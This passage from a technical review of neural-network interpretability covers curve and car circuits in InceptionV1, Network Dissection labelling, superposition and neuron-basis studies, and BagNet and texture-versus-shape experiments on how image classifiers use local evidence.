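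The rule was much the same at each stage. A shape detector has positive weights from detectors for simpler shapes that lie along the shape, each rotated to match its direction at that point. Gabor filters combine into detectors for short lines, which combine into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and these combine into detectors for full curves. Each family consists of rotated copies of one pattern, so the program could reuse a single rule for every orientation. This let a person specify a circuit of around 50,000 weights without choosing each one.

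Cammarata and colleagues then tested both sets of neurons on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written detectors responded roughly as the trained ones did.

This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because nobody trained the artificial network to match the original. It shows that the proposed steps are enough to detect curves, but the trained network may use other steps, since two different procedures can give similar responses to the same drawings. The artificial neurons also matched the trained ones less well on colour and texture, which the trained neurons largely ignore. Some of the many small weights that the researchers left unexplained may deal with colour and texture.

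Matching the trained neurons on drawn curves also does not meet Gabriel Goh's standard for a faithful translation. To meet it, the hand-written neurons would have to replace the trained ones in InceptionV1 without reducing the model's accuracy.

### What the selected circuits leave out

These circuits may be easier to understand than most. Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. The neurons they understood were concentrated where circuits are easiest to read. Olah also told the audience that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

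Even a well-understood neuron has many connections that do not appear in its diagram. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, raised this objection to the car circuit, whose diagram shows only three of the 512 channels in the layer before the car neuron. They asked what justifies choosing those three and how much of the neuron's behaviour remains without the rest. They also pointed out that explaining car detection by wheels and windows leaves open how the network detects wheels and windows in the layer before.

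The chains are also short. If one weighted sum followed by ReLU counts as a step, the curve circuit has about five steps and the car circuit, as drawn, has one after the part detectors. These operations still count as steps because the later ones use the results of the earlier ones. But someone could accept all of these circuits and still doubt that deep networks carry out long computations. To answer that doubt, researchers would have to follow a chain from the pixels through all 12 layers to a class score, and the published circuits cover only pieces of such a chain.

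*High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly answers the forum commenter's complaint about residual networks. It reports the same family of neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, each time between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Its analysis of the ResNet's weights also found the same two components, fine and smooth, in the same kind of arrangement, so the mechanism matches as well as the neurons.

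However, the analysed ResNet weights connect the first and second convolutions of a single residual block. The result shows that one block's correction can contain a readable circuit, but not that a later block uses what an earlier block added to the residual stream. The "massaging" view casts doubt on this second kind of step.

### Finding circuits automatically

Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the ten curve detectors, but they spent months. They responded to worries about the effort by saying that the basic function of a family of neurons is usually clear at a glance, and that only the details take so long. This is fair for curves, but no one can tell at a glance which of several hundred connections matter. Later researchers tried to automate the search for those connections.

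Hamblin and colleagues started from a single channel and removed as much of the network as they could while preserving that channel's responses. They scored each small grid of weights by how much removing it should affect the channel, and kept only the highest-scoring grids. They calculated the scores from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the channel is to each weight. They did this for 60 channels in each of several networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and an 18-layer ResNet, and compared the original and pruned responses on 2,000 images. Choosing grids by these scores preserved the responses better than keeping the largest weights. Some channels needed very few connections to keep their behaviour, while others needed many more.

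The method also works for a channel's response to a single image. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to a channel that detects concentric circles in AlexNet, a network the OpenAI group had not studied in such detail. The channel used separate sets of weights to respond to arcs at different rotations, but the same set for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. This fits the idea that the network builds circles from oriented curves.

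Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, returned to the car circuit. They scored each connection by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by its influence on the next layer, then averaging over 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. They kept five neurons per layer. The method recovered the car neuron and all three of the parts that Olah and colleagues had found by hand, so the original choice was not arbitrary. It also found other neurons that respond to cars, which the original circuit had left out.

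A second experiment tested whether a network uses such circuits. Rajaram and colleagues made composite pictures from pairs of ImageNet classes, such as a sports car and a loafer, and retrained InceptionV1 to name the pair. Then they silenced the circuit for one class in the pair. When they silenced the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car and a loafer, it gave roughly equal probabilities to every pair that included a loafer, so it had lost the intermediate result for the sports car but kept the one for the loafer.

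This passes the removing test, since the network fails in the predicted way. The experiment shows that the network uses intermediate results, but it reveals little about how the network combines them. The last operation could still be simple addition. If the final score for each pair were the sports-car score plus the loafer score, deleting one would leave all the loafer pairs with equal scores, as observed.

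In the same experiment, Rajaram and colleagues chose neurons by the size of their weights, as Olah and colleagues had done for cars. Silencing these neurons had a negligible effect, about the same as silencing random ones. A large weight contributes nothing if the neuron it comes from is inactive on the pictures being tested. The car circuit held up in the comparison, but a diagram drawn from weights alone needs to be checked against real activations.

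They also applied the method to a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, that has residual connections. Writing in a picture easily misleads CLIP, and it was right only 3% of the time on traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them. After the researchers removed a text-detecting circuit, which made up 6% of the connections in one layer, it was right 87% of the time. The circuit includes links along the shortcuts, so this is better evidence about residual networks than a mechanism inside one block, although it shows only what the circuit does, not how it reads text.

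Pruning can also produce circuits that outperform the full network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes circuits for whole categories that needed a median of 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the circuit can replace it. With about 13% of the connections, the median score peaked at 188% of the full network's. The researchers suspect that the full network contains pathways that interfere with one another, and that it needs inhibition to manage them. If so, pruning removes part of what the network does. A circuit that outperforms the full network can't be a faithful account of that network's computation, though it may be a good detector.

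More recent work builds circuits from directions in a layer's activations instead of from neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, learns to describe those activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set, which can separate meanings that share a neuron. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses these directions to look for circuits in later layers, where polysemantic neurons had hindered earlier work. The procedure removes one direction and finds which direction in the next layer changes most. In the examples, the connected directions drew mainly on the 5×5 filters in each layer, which suggests that these filters form partly separate pathways through the network.

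*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) had already applied the same tool to the best-known circuit and reported curve features in the gaps between the original ten neurons. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that neither the neurons nor the extra features are the natural units. Its method groups directions into blocks that can each represent a quantity with several dimensions, and a single block covered curves at every orientation. On this account, the network represents orientation as one continuous angle, and the separate curve detectors are samples of it. The network could still build lines from edges and curves from lines, but the intermediate result would be closer to "a curve at 40 degrees" than to ten yes-or-no answers.

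The block also explains an odd finding in the earlier work, that some families of curve neurons respond the same way to a curve and to its copy rotated by 180 degrees. These neurons read from a component of the block that repeats twice per full rotation, rather than from the one that repeats once.

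## Whether such readings hold in middle and upper layers

To find out how typical the readable neurons in the published circuits are, researchers need a method that scores every channel in a layer, including those nobody can interpret. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presented one, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) then applied it to more networks and training tasks.

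### Labelling every channel

The method needs pictures in which people have already marked what is where. Bau and colleagues merged several such collections into one, with 1,197 concepts that range from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels. For each channel, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass every picture through the network and record the channel's activation at each position.
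2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and keep the area above the threshold. This area is the channel's mask, $M$.
4. Compare the mask with the area $L_c$ that people labelled with concept $c$, adding up over the pictures:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

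5. Give the channel the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a channel's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled cars cover 3,000 and the two share 400, the union is 3,600 pixels. The score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11, which is high enough for the channel to count as a car detector.

A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. If the masks and the cars each covered 1,000 pixels, they would need to share only 77. But high scores are often impossible because the masks cover only 0.5% of positions by design. For a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, a mask entirely inside it would score just 0.1, and a mask placed at random would score about 0.005. Zhou and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

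### More objects towards the top

To check the labels, the group had human raters examine channels in a version of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, that was trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Some raters described each channel after seeing the image patches that activated it most strongly, and others judged whether the description was valid. The table gives the number of channels that people could interpret.

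| Layer | Interpretable channels | Colours, textures, materials | Parts, objects, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 100 | 26 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 110 | 137 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 100 | 158 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 43 | 151 |

The upper layers of AlexNet were easier to interpret than the lower ones, and the kinds of concept changed across layers much as the textbook hierarchy predicts. The automatic labels were less reliable than descriptions written by people. Among the interpretable channels, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions in the first layer, and 71% and 91% in the fifth.

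Zhou and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of several networks by counting how many different concepts had at least one detector. A 152-layer ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. In every network they examined layer by layer, the higher layers had more detectors for objects and scenes. They concluded that depth encourages such detectors.

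The ranking supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because a layer with more channels has more chances to match a concept. The last layer of the 152-layer ResNet has 2,048 channels, compared with 512 for VGG, which had the most concepts per channel. When Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 channels to 768, many more concepts appeared, although the network was no deeper and its accuracy barely changed.

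The training task also affected the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour.

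### A label is not a mechanism

Network Dissection does not use the network's weights. The car detector of Olah and colleagues combines wheels with windows, while another channel might compare each patch with one large template of a car. If both fired in the same places, Network Dissection would label both "car". Under the four tests for a step, the method is a form of reading. It is stricter than a linear probe because nobody trains a classifier on the channel, but it does not show whether later layers use the result.

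A label can name the wrong property even when it is meant only to describe what excites a channel. For one channel in AlexNet's fourth layer, the method chose "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the patches that excited the channel most, but a crosswalk detector might use evidence about roads, whereas a detector for horizontal lines needs only stripes. Testing the channel on pictures of stripes on shirts or blinds would help to decide between the labels.

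Retraining gives some evidence that visual patterns underlie many of the labels. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on scenes. Of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. Among those that changed, the old and new concepts were similar in shape in 47 cases, texture in 31 and colour in 18, but in object type in only 13. One channel went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. "White dog" accurately described what had activated it most before retraining, but the pattern it still detected afterwards was presumably something white with a certain texture.

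A further experiment separates labels from computation altogether. Suppose one neuron's activation *d* signals dogs and another's, *c*, signals cars. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives two new neurons:

$$u = \frac{d + c}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c - d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Neither $u$ nor $v$ cleanly represents one thing, but no information is lost, because $(u - v)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers $d$. The next layer can build this correction into its weights, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

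Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. After Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation, compared with 51.9% without it.

Earlier researchers had found that random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as single neurons. The 80% fall is strong evidence against that view and supports studying neurons one at a time. But it also means that the number of labelled channels cannot measure how a network computes, since two networks that give the same answers can have very different numbers of labelled channels.

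The experiment also showed a weakness in judging neurons by eye. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked as consistent as those for a real neuron, although the rotated direction overlapped less with the concept across the whole collection. Top images show only what activates a neuron most strongly, as do the images that feature visualisation builds from noise, so a person who looks only at these may miss most of what the neuron responds to.

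Normal training can have a similar effect. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised its accuracy slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but greatly reduced the number of concepts with detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its activations more easily during training. The effect can't be decisive in every design, because ResNets use batch normalisation throughout and the 152-layer ResNet still had the most detectors.

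### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The two rotated neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example in a trained network is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this example in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Network Dissection would tend to miss such cases because it keeps only the best-matching label for each channel.

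The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The layer stores each feature as a direction nearly at right angles to the others, and relies on few features being present at once. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity.

For example, two neurons can store three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, so all three readings are correct. If the first two features occur together, their readings fall to 0.5 each, and if all three do, every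 reading is 0 because the activations cancel out. Three directions can't all be nearly perpendicular to each other with only two neurons, but a layer with hundreds of neurons has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

The rotated dog and car neurons involve no superposition, since there are two neurons for two features, and the next layer can separate the features perfectly. In other cases, a network might represent a feature nonlinearly, so that no single direction corresponds to it.

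A network can compute in steps despite rotation or superposition. In the example with three features, a later unit can recover the first feature and use it as an intermediate result, even though neither neuron represents only that feature. Polysemantic neurons make the steps harder for people to find.

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find them anyway. For a layer's activations $x$, the autoencoder computes a longer list of numbers $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

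$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second pushes most of the numbers in $f$ towards zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the available directions and together form a dictionary.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that such a dictionary supplied the missing curve detectors in the network's early layers and could also split some polysemantic neurons there into features with more consistent meanings. This is encouraging, but people could already interpret most neurons in those layers, so the upper layers are a harder test.

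Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split neurons in another way, by tracing what makes them fire. Their method finds the part of the network that makes a neuron respond to each "pure" feature, then splits the neuron into several "virtual" neurons with one meaning each. If cats and cars excite a neuron through separate earlier channels, there is a good case for calling them two features, but if they excite it through the same channels, the neuron may be detecting something they have in common.

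### Cammarata's second look

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the car circuit with Olah in 2019 but has since concluded that they misread it. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study its neurons directly.

The cat and car neuron is in the tenth of InceptionV1's 12 layers. Cammarata looked at its images again and decided that it detects V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train to the list of things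 it responds to. It also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V-shape.

Cammarata reinterprets the car circuit in a similar way. In 2020 the group thought that the network stored its car signal among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes passages from the essay that describe more than a hundred "pose" neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting one pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. A car and a dog facing the same way could then excite the same neuron because they share a pose.

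The more important evidence comes from retraining. Cammarata and colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata then retrained the model with architectural changes that later designers had adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

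Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have mixed them the most, but they did not.

This is the most direct evidence so far about the upper layers of a convolutional network, and it makes superposition look much less important there. But that conclusion depends on what counts as one concept. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

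The worry is reasonable, because almost any set of images has something in common if the description is vague enough. "V-shape" is more specific, since it also predicts responses to flames and pool tables, and weak responses to round things. Dreyer and colleagues' approach suggests also checking whether cats and cars excite the neuron largely through the same earlier channels, as they should if the description is right.

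The new label makes a late neuron easier to read, but it replaces two kinds of object with a shape. It doesn't settle whether the network computes in steps, because a layer full of V-shape detectors could be fully readable and still do little more than match patterns.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the other recent evidence for readable neurons comes from language models. These are usually transformers, and "neuron" here means a hidden unit in one of the MLP blocks within their layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

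Cammarata's most quoted figure also comes from a language model, Qwen3-32B. In a preliminary audit, about 90% of the model's neuron "poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. The 90% figure has no direct counterpart in InceptionV1, where ReLU removes negative activations. Thezvi cautions against comparing it with the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project judged interpretable in 2023, because the two audits measured different things.

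Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions more strictly on another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Passages written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

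Researchers could run the same tests on an image classifier. A description such as "V-shapes" would have to predict the neuron's activations on new images and work as a replacement for the neuron in the network. These requirements are much stricter than fitting the images that activate the neuron most.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

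That result doesn't carry over directly to convolutional networks. Shone and Dunlap could interpret a neuron's output because it goes into a residual stream that they could translate into words. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, and a ResNet's doesn't correspond to words. But researchers could run an equivalent test on a ResNet by measuring which class scores a channel raises or lowers. A channel that responds to both stripes and crosswalks might have a single effect on the network's output.

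Readable neurons also don't guarantee that people can follow the whole computation. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same error limit to 23 open language models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person tracing one answer through the largest model would have far more parts to follow, however clear each part was.

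### Labels in a residual network

Residual networks also complicate such readings, because after a residual block each channel holds its old value plus the block's correction. If this sum is high wherever there is a wheel, Network Dissection labels the channel "wheel". But the wheel signal may already have been in the old value, with the block adding almost nothing, or the block may have computed it from other channels. If the two terms respond to different things, their sum can respond to either, much like the unions in InceptionV1.

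The third stage of the 152-layer ResNet has 36 blocks. Suppose the fifth makes one channel respond to wheels and the later blocks leave that channel unchanged. The method would then find a wheel detector after 32 successive blocks, although only the fifth computed it. The high count for the 152-layer ResNet therefore shows that many concepts are present near the top, but not how many blocks helped to compute them. Scoring each block's input, correction and sum separately would better show where each concept first appears.

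The shortcuts may also make such tracking easier. In a plain network, each layer can in principle rotate its activations independently if the next layer undoes the rotation. Within a stage of a residual network, every block adds to the same channels, so rotating one block's output but not the others' would mix up the features in the sum. Shone and Dunlap found a similar consistency in language models, where a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most of the other layers they moved it to.

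## Evidence that image classifiers rely on local patterns

A network can detect thousands of nameable things and still classify an image by counting them. It might identify a dog from how the fur, ears and snout fit together, or it might only add up the evidence from each part. To find out, researchers have removed the arrangement of the parts, or one kind of cue, and measured how much accuracy remains. A finding about which cues a classifier uses, such as fur or outlines, may not show how it combines them, and only the combination bears directly on whether the network computes in steps.

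### A network limited to small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use the arrangement of distant parts of an image. They started from a 50-layer ResNet and replaced most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. In the three versions of this network, called BagNet, each unit receives input from a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and the largest patch covers about 2% of the image.

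BagNet turns each image patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts these into a score for every class. The network then averages each class's scores over all the patches, which makes it a bag-of-local-features model.

BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and for 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%, and the best bag-of-features systems before deep learning reached 75%.

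The highest-scoring patches show how this is possible. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on them. They often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish in photos. This method also causes mistakes, such as classifying a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apple. In principle, a picture of five loose wheels would give BagNets stronger evidence for a bicycle than a picture of a real bicycle.

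A network can therefore largely solve ImageNet without using global structure, though deeper networks may have learned a different method. BagNet could also still compute in steps within each patch, because it limits the distance over which parts can interact but not the number of operations. Each patch passes through a deep stack of layers, which could detect a beak by combining edges and curves over several dependent operations.

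An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends by averaging over positions and applying a linear classifier, so its class scores have the same form as BagNet's. In ResNet-50, however, the receptive field at each position can cover most or all of the picture. Whether the network relies on local patterns therefore depends on how much it uses that wider view.

### How closely standard networks resemble BagNets

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with several standard networks. The class scores of the 33-pixel version had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network, and both were less accurate on many of the same classes. This similarity is only suggestive, because two good classifiers should agree on most pictures however they work.

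They also used the scores of the 17-pixel BagNet to choose which parts of a picture to hide. Masking the 100 most important 8×8 squares, about 13% of the image, lowered the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for a 152-layer ResNet. Masking these squares had a larger effect than masking squares chosen by methods with access to the networks' own workings. This is good evidence that all these networks use similar parts of an image, but it doesn't show whether they also use the arrangement of those parts, since hiding a beak would also lower the score of a network that depended on the beak's exact position relative to the neck.

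Another of their experiments tests combination directly. Let $\ell(x)$ be a class score and $\delta_i$ the change that masks patch $i$. If the network only adds up evidence from separate patches, then

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Suppose hiding a bicycle's wheel lowers its score by 2 and hiding its frame lowers it by 3. In a bag-of-features model, hiding both lowers the score by 5. But if a network adds 5 points for a bicycle only when both parts are visible, hiding either one lowers the score by 5, and so does hiding both. The separate drops then add up to 10, while the drop from hiding both is 5.

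Brendel and Bethge measured the correlation between the loss from hiding all the parts together and the sum of the losses from hiding each part separately. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, which makes it look much like a bag of features at that scale. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interactions. The measure can miss some interactions because correlation ignores scale. If the loss from hiding all the parts together were always exactly half the sum, the correlation would be perfect even though the two were never equal.

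VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy on pictures whose parts had lost their arrangement, scoring 79.4% compared with 90.1% on the originals. However, the algorithm that produced these pictures matches statistics of a network's hidden layers, which makes this an easy test for VGG-type networks. The algorithm does not work for ResNets or DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part", which seems fair for VGG-16 and less certain for the deeper networks.

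### Arrangement that a network uses but does not need

In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) scrambled positions inside the network instead of in the picture. They randomly shuffled every channel's grid before each of the later convolutions. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel images in 100 classes.

A normally trained VGG-16 had an accuracy of 74.10%. Shuffling the inputs to its last four convolutional layers during testing reduced this to 23.49%, but a new VGG-16 trained with the same shuffling reached 74.07%. The spatial arrangement in those layers is therefore unnecessary for the task, although the normal network depends on it in some way. The drop does not show exactly how, because shuffling each channel separately also breaks up signals that belong to the same place.

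Fan and colleagues then trained a version with shuffling in the last seven of the 13 convolutional layers, and accuracy fell only to 71.44%. This is weaker evidence for a bag of features than it seems, because the network could have encoded how the parts fit together before any shuffling took place. In the standard VGG-16 layout, a unit in the sixth layer already has a receptive field of 32 pixels, the full width of these small images. When shuffling began after the third layer, where the receptive field is only 10 pixels, accuracy was 57.05%.

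ResNets gave similar results. A ResNet-50 with shuffling in about half of its layers lost only 2.48 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. This suggests that many later layers can be useful without comparing positions, though they could still combine channels in several steps.

Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, scrambled every CIFAR-10 image in the same way for training and testing. As the scrambling became more severe, convolutional networks gradually lost their advantage over fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole input. On images that kept only the texture of each object, scrambling made little difference for either type of network. Combining neighbouring parts therefore helps a network recognise objects, but those parts need not be far apart, because complete scrambling also destroys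 the small patches that a BagNet uses.

### Texture against shape

The best-known evidence for local patterns comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The researchers made 1,280 of these images by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another. The shapes and textures came from 16 everyday categories, and people and networks had to choose one category for each image.

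Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then made Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helps to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures, not the network's design.

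They also trained BagNets on the new pictures. The table shows top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture. The ImageNet accuracy for the 33-pixel BagNet differs slightly from Brendel and Bethge's.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
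| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

This comparison is better evidence about computation than the cat with elephant skin. The gap between ResNet-50 and the largest BagNet grows from 6.5 percentage points to 30, so ResNet-50 must be using information from areas wider than 33 pixels. This doesn't show that it computes in steps, because a single large template of a cat's outline would also need a wide view. A network's preference for shape or texture doesn't prove whether it computes in steps or only matches patterns.

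Geirhos and colleagues suggested that ordinary ImageNet networks take a "shortcut" by using textures, since textures are enough to classify the images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this idea to many other failures of deep learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training pictures and on similar test pictures but isn't the rule people intended, so it fails when conditions change. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) gives the example of a network that labels the same object differently when the surroundings change. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, also link shortcuts to bias towards majority groups.

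Identifying a tench by the fingers holding it is a shortcut of this kind. "Shortcut" describes a poor choice of evidence, which a network can still process in a complex way. Detecting fingers, for example, may take several dependent operations, from edges to outlines to a hand.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the texture experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that its "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread these textures over the background as well as the object. Participants in the experiment answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

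*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the shape percentage does not show how often a network recognises anything at all. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same percentage as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all the usual classes, their average accuracy on the conflicting images was 4% for shapes and 21% for textures. On a new set of clearer images, each with only one cue, their accuracy was 46% for shapes and 63% for textures, so these networks can evidently use both cues.

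Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, then used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network.

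| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |

They concluded that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and that better training can reduce this dependence. This is a reasonable correction to the claim about texture, although by their own measure the filter removed only about half of the texture. They also chose mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and such pictures probably contain more redundant evidence than usual.

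The correction replaces one local cue with another, so the broader case that classifiers rely on local evidence still holds. With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy on images whose 75-pixel tiles had been shuffled. A tile of that size often contains a whole beak or eye, and BagNets recognise animals by such parts.

The 6×6 shuffle is harder to interpret. Its tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window moved across the picture one pixel at a time avoids a seam at only about 2% of its positions. A pure bag of 33-pixel features would therefore lose almost all of its intact patches. The fall to 28% shows that the network needs features that cross the seams, but not whether it compares one part with another.

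High accuracy on shuffled tiles also doesn't show that an observer ignores arrangement. People did best on both shuffles, even though they can use global shape. They can recognise an elephant by its outline or, if shuffling destroys the outline, by its trunk. Removing a cue shows whether an observer needs it on those pictures, but an observer may use a cue without needing it when other cues are enough to identify the object.

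### The same pieces in two arrangements

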